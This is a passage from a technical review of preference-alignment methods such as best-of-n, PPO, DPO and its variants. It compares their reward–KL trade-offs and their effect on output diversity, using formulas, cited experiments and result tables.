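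At small n the gap can be substantial. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that closes it, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as λ goes to zero. As n grows, the soft version's output approaches the tilted distribution with β = λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With n = 16, this bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 0.1 it is 344 nats, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. In the paper's three-response example, ordinary best-of-n stays visibly off the reward–KL frontier until n is about 50, while the soft version stays close to it at every n.

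Soft best-of-n could therefore serve as a check on trained models, since at moderate β it gives, without any training, a rough estimate of how diverse the PPO and DPO target is. Another reason to use it is that softer selection reduces the harm from a poor reward model (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*).

### What selection does to entropy and meaning

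The identity between KL and entropy implies that best-of-n loses entropy equal to its KL, minus any rise in the average negative log-probability of the chosen responses under the reference. If a response's reward rank is unrelated to its reference likelihood, this average does not rise, and best-of-16 on long answers loses 1.84 nats of sequence entropy, or about 3% for a model whose answers have 60 nats.

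Suppose instead that the top-ranked responses are on average 10 nats less probable than the bottom-ranked ones, perhaps because they are longer, with a steady trend in between. Best-of-16 then raises sequence entropy by 2.6 nats. If the top-ranked responses are 10 nats more probable instead, entropy falls by 6.2 nats. The KL is 1.84 nats in all three cases.

Best-of-n can also return only responses that came up among the n draws, so a meaning with reference probability p can make up at most 1 − (1−p)^n of its output. A KL limit alone does not impose this cap. If the reference expresses a meaning 1% of the time, best-of-16 can express it at most 15% of the time, whereas a trained model with the same KL of 1.84 nats could express it 55% of the time.

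The safeguard is weak for meanings that were already common. If the reference model advises taking a job in half its answers and the reward model always ranks those answers higher, best-of-16 will advise against the job about once in 65,000 answers. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. A tiny gap would barely change a tilted distribution with a moderate β, but best-of-n can turn it into near-total agreement.

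### The cost of measuring it

How much variety of meaning best-of-n loses on real prompts therefore has to be measured, which takes a lot of compute. Sampling 16 independent best-of-16 outputs for one prompt takes 256 generations and 256 reward scores. Kirk and colleagues' design, with 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, takes 8,000 generations for a trained model and 128,000 for best-of-16.

Reusing one pool of responses takes less compute but biases the result. Suppose a researcher draws 64 responses and keeps the best response from each of 16 random subsets of 16. The best response in the pool is in about a quarter of the subsets, so about four of the 16 outputs are identical and the measured diversity is too low. Taking the top 16 of a pool of 256 avoids duplicates, but it samples roughly from the best sixteenth of the reference's responses. That distribution has a KL of log 16, or 2.77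 nats, instead of the 1.84 nats of best-of-16.

Sentence-BERT distance requires fewer generations. Two independent best-of-16 outputs per prompt, which take 32 generations, give an unbiased estimate when averaged over many prompts. This doesn't work for the Vendi score or EAD, which depend on the size of the output set.

### The few measurements that exist

Few studies have measured the per-input diversity of best-of-n. Kirk and colleagues did so for best-of-16, and Janiak and colleagues include best-of-16 in a comparison of finished models. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) instead measures the variety of wording across a whole dataset. With best-of-2 on watermarked output from Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 under one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 under another. The KL of best-of-2 is at most 0.19 nats,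 so a large change was unlikely. The paper also states that best-of-n reduces variety within a prompt "by definition". Best-of-n does discard all but one of its n samples, but that doesn't determine how much the returned answers would differ if a user repeated the prompt.

Models trained to imitate best-of-n need only one generation per answer, so measuring their diversity takes little compute. But the three main papers on such models focus on other outcomes. Gui and colleagues train on the best and worst of n responses and use response length to track unwanted change. Sessa and colleagues report rewards, reward quantiles and KL.

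Sessa and colleagues do provide indirect evidence. They minimise a mixture of forward and reverse KL, because a forward-KL fit can spread probability too widely and a reverse-KL fit can collapse onto too few responses. In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, an equal mixture brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures. Training on the reverse KL alone left the forward KL higher, which suggests that the model gave too little probability to some responses that best-of-8 would return. Training on the forward KL alone gave lower reward quantiles.

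Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) use only the reverse KL in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. They trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews and compared win rate, average reward and KL across many settings. Best-of-n had the best trade-off, even though they calculated its KL with the upper-bound formula, which can overstate it. Among the trained models, their method supplied half of the points on the frontier for both win rate against KL and average reward against KL. DPO supplied 42% of the points for win rate and PPO 4%, but for average reward PPO supplied 33% and DPO 10%. Whether PPO or DPO is more efficient at matched KL can therefore depend on how a study measures success.

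Their summarisation experiment also varied the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make a model's choices more random. DPO was competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.75 and 1 its average reward fell close to that of the SFT model or below it. PPO's reward fell less. This fits Ji and colleagues' prediction that DPO leaves more probability on poor responses. But the methods were not at matched KL, so DPO's settings could also explain the drop.

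## Experiments that plot reward against KL

If PPO and DPO reached the reward–KL frontier, they would have the same output distribution at the same KL and so be equally diverse. How far they fall short therefore matters for diversity as well as reward. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave conflicting results on which kind of training gets more reward at a given KL. Later experiments explain part of the conflict, and in one, both PPO and DPO fell well below the frontier.

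### PPO and best-of-n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how the quality of a model's answers changes as optimisation raises their score from an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. They used its scores to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those pairs. They then optimised the proxy's score with PPO and best-of-n, mostly starting from a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters.

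The gold score rose at first and then fell, because both methods began to exploit the proxy's errors. If d is the square root of KL and the starting score is zero, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

PPO: R = d (a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the PPO curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero and probably fails near there, so it is less useful for comparisons at very low KL.

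PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and more KL before the score began to fall. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n with the usual formula, which is an upper bound, so using the exact KL could only widen the gap.

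However, almost all of these PPO runs had a KL penalty of zero, so nothing in their objective favoured reaching a given reward at a low KL. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how efficient PPO is with a well-chosen penalty. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

They concluded that KL is a poor measure of how much optimisation different methods have done. Some changes to a model add KL but are unrelated to reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Methods can still be compared at matched KL, but two models with the same KL may have changed in very different ways.

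### DPO and PPO on film reviews

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO plotted reward against KL, and DPO did best. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on IMDb film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, which also picked the winner in each of DPO's training pairs. The researchers could therefore compute the true reward for every response, which is not possible when the reward is meant to represent human preferences.

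The experiment consisted of 22 training runs. The PPO runs used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the remaining runs included simpler baselines. Each run was evaluated every 100 steps on test prompts, for average true reward and KL over whole responses. DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

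PPO must have lost in that last case because it optimised its objective poorly. It had the true reward, and no method can beat the optimum of PPO's objective at the same KL. DPO had less information, since its data recorded which of two continuations was more positive but not by how much. A better implementation of PPO or better settings should narrow the gap.

Rafailov and colleagues ran two versions of PPO with the true reward, one off the shelf and one that they had modified to normalise rewards and tuned further. PPO with a learned reward used the same modifications. The result therefore doesn't come from a single untuned implementation, but it still depends on one team's tuning of PPO, which is known to be very sensitive to its settings.

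The result also depends on one small task, in which adding a little praise often raises the reward. DPO's lead in average reward did not hold up even on this kind of task. In the film-review experiment of Amini, Vieira and colleagues, more of the points on the reward-KL frontier came from PPO than from DPO.

For larger models, Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates without matching KL. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell towards that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Amini, Vieira and colleagues later found the opposite on a summarisation task, where DPO lost more reward as temperature rose. Raising the temperature is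 the usual way to get more varied answers, so it would be useful to know which result is typical, but neither study can separate the effect of the method from the effect of KL.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training at equal KL. They used the squared loss of IPO for both, so the only difference was where the responses came from. They tested neither PPO nor DPO, although their result looks like the reverse of the DPO paper's.

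Tang and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. Offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to pick winners among fresh responses from the model in training. Each language model and proxy had 770 million parameters. The gold model scored every checkpoint by its win rate over 2,048 prompts against a fixed, strong baseline that had been trained online with the gold model's preferences.

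On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, for both kinds of training. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL and always had the higher peak. Its advantage was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness, and the peaks were closer together for the other two datasets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' PPO curve also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods.

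Tuning can't easily explain this gap, because the offline runs were tuned more. The online runs used a single configuration, with β = 0.1 and 4,000 steps, while the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. The KL estimates were fairly noisy, since each used one response to each of 256 prompts, so small horizontal distances on the plots mean little.

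Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. For this one, they saved every pair that an online run had generated. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because it repeats the same updates. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same responses, but each pair no longer updates the version of the model that generated it. Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Apparently a wide range of responses is not enough, and the pairs need to come from a model close to the current one.

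Another explanation was that the responses in the offline datasets were too poor. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs of much better responses from the fully trained online models. Offline training on these pairs produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked better, probably because training starts from that model. The model seems to learn little about the responses it does write from good responses it would almost never write.

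Changing the loss or the model size didn't remove the gap either. With plain fine-tuning on the winning responses, online training still did better on most datasets, though not on Chatbot Arena. The gap narrowed only slowly as models grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

The winning responses in the dataset became less probable during training, with the largest drop in the offline runs, so probability must have moved to responses outside the dataset. This shift increases KL without necessarily raising the win rate, which could explain some of the offline runs' inefficiency. Its effect on diversity depends on whether the probability spread over many new responses or concentrated on a few, which a plot of win rate against KL cannot show.

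The two studies are compatible if online sampling helps but PPO, as run in 2023, lost more through poor optimisation than it gained from fresh responses. They also measured success differently. In the film-review experiment, DPO learned from labels produced by the true reward, and one version of PPO trained on the true reward itself. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the online runs learned the gold model's preferences only through a proxy, which makes their lead more impressive.

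### Frontiers from 2025 and 2026

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports some of both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and used GPT-5.2 to judge its responses against those of the SFT model. At low KL, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at similar KL. As KL rose, DPO's win rate peaked and then declined, although the model kept getting better at ranking held-out preference pairs. GRPO showed no such decline over the range they tested, so DPO's advantage at low KL doesn't show how the two methods compare at high KL.

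They also swept the regularisation settings for online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO, and for PPO and several related methods. When all of these methods used the same reward model on fresh responses, the frontiers for the DPO-type and PPO-type methods were nearly indistinguishable. This supports the interpretation of Tang and colleagues' experiments that the source of the responses matters more than the choice of loss. If this holds generally, asking whether PPO or DPO is more efficient is partly misguided, because online DPO behaves like PPO.

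The ranking again depended on the measure of success. With each method at its chosen settings on the same dialogues, the results were:

| Method | Win rate against SFT | Score from a separate reward model |
|--|--|--|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 |

DPO did better on win rate and the online methods did better on reward. Amini, Vieira and colleagues found the same split between DPO and PPO on film reviews. The differences in win rate are not very reliable, since PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across three random seeds. These models were not at matched KL.

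Two online methods can also be equally efficient. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their method, KLQ. KLQ learns to predict the remaining penalised reward after each token. It expresses this prediction through the model's log-ratio to the reference, so improving the prediction also updates the model. They prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. They trained billion-parameter models on Reddit summarisation and on dialogue, varied the penalty coefficient, and plotted final reward against KL. The two methods' curves nearly coincided, and most of the remaining differences looked like noise.

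Even so, GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty coefficient on both datasets. This suggests that models with similar reward and KL can produce noticeably different text. But the evidence is weak, because Brown and colleagues used only 32 prompts per dataset and paired models by coefficient rather than by measured KL.

Many papers report only one point per method, which isn't enough for a comparison at matched KL. For example, *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, GRPO, DPO and its own method, RGPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. RGPO replaces PPO's hard limit on each update with a smooth one. Over three seeds, the average KLs were 0.434 for PPO, 0.778 for GRPO, 0.364 for RGPO and 0.079 for DPO. RGPO's reward was 14.8% higher than PPO's at a lower KL, so it clearly beat that PPO configuration, but PPO with a different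 penalty might have done better.

The results don't support a similar conclusion about DPO, because its KL was less than a fifth of PPO's. If the DPO model had been more diverse, the reason could have been that it had hardly moved from the reference model. If these KL figures are totals over whole responses, the DPO model was even closer to the reference than best-of-2 sampling, which has a KL of about 0.19 nats.

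### How far each method is from the optimum

All of these experiments compare methods with one another. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, instead estimated the frontier itself and measured how far below it each method falls. Their starting point is that the log-ratio between the tilted distribution π* and the reference is r/β minus a constant. Averaging this under π*, averaging it again under the reference, and subtracting gives

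reward gain = β · [ KL( π* ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π* ) ]

Nobody can sample directly from the π* in this formula, but it is a reweighted version of the reference model, so reference samples are enough to estimate it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference model, scored them, and weighted each in proportion to exp(r/β). The weighted average of the reward estimates the expected reward of π*. Dividing that average by β and subtracting the log of the unweighted average of exp(r/β) gives the KL. Repeating this for values of β from 0.01 to 10 traces the frontier without training any models.

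The experiment covered Reddit summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model and safe responses to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier at every n. PPO, GRPO and DPO were substantially below it at every KL tested, even though the plot shows only the best run from an extensive search over settings for each method. Earlier theory had shown that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, and this experiment found the same for average reward.

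The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained methods. Best-of-n uses the reward model to select every answer it returns, whereas a trained model must have learned which answers earn reward. DPO is at a further disadvantage wherever its implicit reward differs from the reward model. The estimated frontier is also least reliable at high KL. With 10,000 samples, the estimated KL can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and when β is small a few responses carry nearly all the weight. Near that limit, best-of-n needed an n of almost 10,000, which takes far too much compute for ordinary use.

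Still, a gap this wide means, by Dymetman's identities, that the PPO and DPO models had output distributions quite different from the optimum they share in theory, so they may have lost either more diversity than that optimum or less.

### What the plots leave open about diversity

In Gao and colleagues' experiment with KL penalties, different models reached the same KL and gold score. They trained models using PPO with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL that a run had reached, so a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. At the same KL, however, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores.

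Two models with the same output distribution would get the same score on every reward model. The penalised and unpenalised models got different proxy scores, so their output distributions must have differed, even though they would share a point on a plot of gold score against KL. That plot would also not show whether one model was much more repetitive than the other. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings, but one such case is enough to show that models at the same point can write different responses.

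Each point on the plot also averages KL over prompts. A KL of 5 nats can mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on half of them and none on the rest. In the second case, repeated samples from the model could be nearly identical for half the prompts and as varied as the reference model's for the others. Reporting the spread of KL across prompts would show when this might be happening.

Ultra-DPO gives a more specific reason not to infer diversity from efficiency. The method adds an online term to DPO's loss that rewards the model's own responses according to how much more likely they are under the model than under the reference. He and colleagues show that the gradient of this term is exactly a multiple of the gradient of KL from the reference. In the settings that worked best, the multiple was positive, so the term pushes KL up. Since KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy, raising it must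 lower the model's entropy, move the model towards responses that were improbable under the reference, or both.

Ultra-DPO had higher reward than the online methods at the same KL, and its win rate kept improving at KLs where offline DPO's had begun to decline. It was one of the most efficient methods in these experiments, but part of its training signal may directly reduce variety. Win rate, reward and KL don't show whether it does. Entropy measured over whole responses would show whether that part of the signal increased or reduced variety, and semantic diversity would show whether any lost entropy was only variation in wording.

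The weighted samples that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use to estimate the frontier could provide a baseline for such measurements. The weights used to compute the optimum's average reward can also be used to compute its average distance between pairs of responses, or a weighted Vendi score. At a KL of 5 nats on one prompt, 10,000 weighted responses have the same entropy as about 67 equally weighted ones. That is enough for a rough comparison with sixteen responses from a PPO or DPO model at the same KL. The comparison would show how much of the lost diversity comes from the reward and how much from each method's deviation from the optimum.

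## Experiments on DPO and its variants that measure KL and diversity

Several papers modify DPO's loss to keep more variety in a model's answers. They report reward–KL plots and diversity scores, but they do not compare diversity at matched KL. A variant may therefore score as more diverse because it preserves more diversity at the same KL, or only because it stayed closer to the reference model, which ordinary DPO can also do with a larger β.

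### Changing what the penalty measures

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the KL penalty with other f-divergences to give a method called f-DPO. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function and u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual reverse KL. Setting f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, which becomes large when the model stops giving responses that the reference often gives. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences fall between these two.

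Solving the new objective for the reward leads, as in ordinary DPO, to a loss on preference pairs:

loss = −E[ log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ) ]

Here f′ is the derivative of f, and u_w and u_l are the ratios for the winning and losing responses. For the usual KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives the standard DPO loss. For the forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u. The derivation requires f′ to be invertible and undefined at u = 0, which rules out some divergences, such as total variation.

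Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the usual KL in the objective and added a control on individual tokens. They had noticed that DPO moves the model away from the reference faster on losing responses than on winning ones. To measure this, they go through a response one position at a time, compute the forward KL between the reference's next-token distribution and the model's, and add up the results. If K_w and K_l are the totals for the winner and the loser, and m is DPO's margin (the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss), their loss is

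loss = −E[ log σ( m − w β (K_l − K_w) ) ]

TDPO1 sets w = 1. Its training can also lower the loss by raising K_w, so TDPO2 treats K_w as a constant when computing gradients. TDPO2 uses w = 0.5 in most experiments. This makes the loser less probable without large changes to the other tokens that the reference might have produced at each step.

### Reward against KL on film reviews

Both groups tested their losses on the film-review task from the original DPO paper, with GPT-2 large as the language model. Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO. They gave PPO the sentiment classifier's true scores and tried four penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3, while f-DPO used β = 0.1. At a given divergence, f-DPO earned more reward under every penalty they tried.

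For the usual KL, this repeats the original DPO result and has the same weakness, a poorly optimised PPO. PPO was further handicapped under the other divergences because its reward normally includes the penalty, and the forward KL penalty can be too large for the value model to predict well. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested PPO with the penalty as a separate loss term. This version did better than standard PPO under the other divergences, but still worse than f-DPO.

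Zeng and colleagues compared TDPO only with DPO. They set β to 0.1 and evaluated each run every 100 steps. At the same KL, TDPO1 had higher reward than DPO, and TDPO2 had higher reward than TDPO1. Raising w to between 1 and 5 gave tighter control of KL but made the reward harder to improve.

Wang and colleagues also plotted reward against entropy on this task, but only for f-DPO. The usual reverse KL gave the lowest entropy, which they attribute to its mode-seeking property, and the forward KL gave the highest. PPO is missing from this plot and from all the paper's diversity tables. The paper bases its claim that f-DPO is more efficient on a comparison with PPO, but bases its claim about diversity on a comparison of DPO losses with one another. Neither comparison shows whether PPO or DPO is more diverse at the same KL.

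The paper does compare f-DPO with PPO on answer quality, using GPT-4 as the judge, and f-DPO did as well or better. But a judge like this can overlook repetition. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 prefers the answer of a DPO model trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence to PPO's, even though it repeats the same sentence about ribosomes several times.

### Diversity on dialogue prompts

Both groups measured diversity on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They drew 25 responses to each test prompt with nucleus sampling, which at each step samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Accuracy here is probably the share of held-out preference pairs that the model ranks correctly; random guessing would score 50%.

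| Study | Method | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Wang and colleagues | DPO (reverse KL) | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| | Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| | α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| | Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |
| Zeng and colleagues | DPO (reverse KL) | 59.43% | 3.196 | – |
| | Forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 | – |
| | TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 | – |
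| | TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 | – |

The two papers report entropy on different scales, and neither defines its measure precisely. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its per-token entropy can't exceed about 10.8 nats. Wang and colleagues' figures are all higher, so they can't be per-token entropies in nats.

The forward KL kept the most entropy in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but its accuracy of 54% was barely better than chance, so this model had learned little from the preference data. The formulas for the two losses may explain why. Reaching 88% confidence in a preference pair takes a margin of 2. At β = 0.1, standard DPO reaches that margin when the log-ratios of the winner and loser differ by 20 nats. With the forward KL, it's enough to make the loser 21 times less likely than it was under the reference, a change of 3 nats.

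These log-ratios are computed on fixed pairs and don't measure KL, but they suggest that the forward-KL model stayed much closer to the reference. Much of its extra diversity probably came from its lower KL. Wang and colleagues don't report KL on this dataset, and DPO with a larger β might have produced a similar mix of low accuracy and high entropy.

The paper's appendix repeats the measurements at other sampling temperatures, and the forward KL still gives more varied wording than standard DPO. But temperature had a larger effect. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 reduced the self-BLEU of standard DPO from 0.880 to 0.798, whereas switching to the forward KL at temperature 1 reduced it only to 0.834.

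TDPO2's result is more impressive, because it had both the highest accuracy and the highest entropy in its experiment. But its gain in accuracy over DPO may be partly due to a weak baseline. The DPO baseline's accuracy was 59%, while Wang and colleagues got 67% from DPO with the same base model and dataset, about as much as TDPO2. The gain in entropy is harder to dismiss, but Zeng and colleagues report KL only for the film reviews and entropy only for the dialogues. TDPO2 limits movement away from the reference on losing responses, so it may have had a lower KL than DPO, which alone could explain some of the gain in entropy.

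### Giving entropy its own weight

Since KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, the usual penalty gives both terms the same weight, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separated the two in a method called Soft Preference Learning. Its objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. Setting α = β gives back the standard objective. Their concern is that the standard optimum exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the reference gives equally often. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

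The DPO-style version of the loss needs only a small change:

loss = −E[ log σ( α log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

At Soft Preference Learning's optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which gives a long response many chances to include a bad token. Soft Preference Learning's optimum keeps the DPO optimum's ranking of whole responses, so the most likely response stays the same. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* introduced a loss of the same form, called H-DPO, mainly to make models less random.

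Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, started from a constraint instead. Their method, QEMPO, seeks the highest entropy among all models whose average reward is at least that of the tilted distribution. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(λr), where λ is the multiplier for the constraint. The reference model doesn't appear in it, so responses with equal reward become equally likely, however strange some of them may be. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also requires the KL to be no higher than the tilted distribution's. Its solution is proportional to

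π_ref^( λ₂/(λ₂+1) ) · exp( λ₁ r/(λ₂+1) )

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the multipliers for the reward and KL constraints.

A small example, calculated here from these formulas, shows the downside of the extra entropy. The reference policy gives four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The most likely answer and one of the others have a reward of 1, and the remaining two have a reward of 0.

| Optimum | Reward | KL | Entropy |
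|--|--|--|--|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.5, α = 1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 1.06 |
| DPO, β = 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| QEMPO, with the reward of DPO at β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

At the same β, Soft Preference Learning has twice the entropy of DPO, but also a lower KL and a much lower reward. DPO could therefore get some of the entropy gain from a larger β. At β = 0.81, DPO has the same KL as Soft Preference Learning and more reward, but still less entropy, so the lower KL explains only part of the gain. QEMPO keeps the reward, but its KL is four times as high as DPO's.

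One of these payments is unavoidable at the exact optimum, because the tilted distribution is the only one that earns its reward at so low a KL. This affects how to read the entropy ordering that Pan and colleagues prove:

- QEMPO-KL has at least as much entropy as the tilted distribution if λ₁/λ₂ = 1/β.
- QEMPO has at least as much entropy as QEMPO-KL if λ ≤ λ₁/(λ₂+1) and λλ₂/λ₁ is close enough to zero.

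These conditions make the inequalities hold for the formulas, but they don't ensure that the models meet the constraints. For instance, with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, QEMPO-KL satisfies the first condition at β = 0.5 and is identical to the Soft Preference Learning model in the table. It has more entropy than DPO, but its reward is 0.83, which violates the requirement to match DPO's 0.97. If QEMPO-KL met both constraints, it would equal the tilted distribution and gain no entropy.

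### Soft Preference Learning against higher sampling temperatures

Slocum and colleagues tested whether their method is a better way to get variety than raising a DPO model's sampling temperature. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogues with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. They sampled the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and also at higher temperatures with min-p, top-p and top-k sampling, which discard unlikely tokens.

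For each model, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity by the distance between the responses' embeddings and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content differed. They measured quality by the win rate on a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, or the cross-entropy under the reference. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than plain temperature sampling on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and beat every sampling rule on six.

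In some of their samples, the DPO model was asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, and it kept using the same name for the doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 gave varied names and readable, if slightly odd, stories. Incoherence can also distort the diversity scores. At the highest temperatures, the language model that rated content diversity gave lower scores, even though the responses were more random.

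The Soft Preference Learning paper reports cross-entropy under the reference model but not KL. If two models have the same cross-entropy, the one with more entropy has the lower KL. So if the paper's diversity scores track entropy, Soft Preference Learning's greater diversity at the same cross-entropy came with lower KL. The experiment is good evidence that Soft Preference Learning beats raising the temperature of one DPO model, but it can't show an advantage over DPO with a stronger KL penalty, because every run used β = 0.1.

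A second experiment used a different Mistral model, trained on a broader preference dataset, to test whether the variety was useful for mathematics. A problem counted as solved if any of up to 128 attempts was correct. On hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 1.1 solved 58.3%, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a temperature of 1.1. Between 30% and 40% of the DPO model's 128 solutions were repeats, and Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO.

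The extra variety was a disadvantage on medium-difficulty problems, where DPO solved 85.3% within 128 attempts and Soft Preference Learning solved 81.1%. On single attempts, DPO solved 9.0% and Soft Preference Learning 5.8%, a proportionally larger gap. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard grade-school problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard problems from a more difficult dataset. A better sampling rule can therefore remove some of the advantage of changing the loss.

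The H-DPO results confirm that the entropy weight α strongly affects diversity in both directions. Standard DPO corresponds to α = 1. Raising α to 1.2 increased entropy from 1.32 to 1.72 and reduced self-BLEU from 0.326 to 0.252. Lowering it to 0.8 reduced entropy to 0.98 and increased self-BLEU to 0.391. The paper's main table of task scores covers only α ≤ 1, so it doesn't show how the extra diversity at 1.2 affected those scores. Slightly less entropy than DPO seemed to help, since α = 0.95 scored 30.7% on a coding benchmark and standard DPO scored 28.8%. These comparisons are at fixed values of α and don't match KL.

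### QEMPO against DPO and Soft Preference Learning

Pan and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a fixed set of preference pairs. They call their baseline RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but it follows a DPO recipe with β = 0.01 and appears to be ordinary DPO. The diversity score averages measures of vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, and GPT-4o rated quality out of 10.

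| Model | Baseline: diversity, quality | QEMPO: diversity, quality | Soft Preference Learning: diversity, quality |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4, 6.30 | 42.9, 6.54 | 42.7, 6.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8, 5.68 | 43.8, 5.82 | 43.6, 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0, 7.90 | 38.7, 7.92 | 40.8, 7.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0, 7.80 | 39.2, 7.84 | 37.2, 6.71 |

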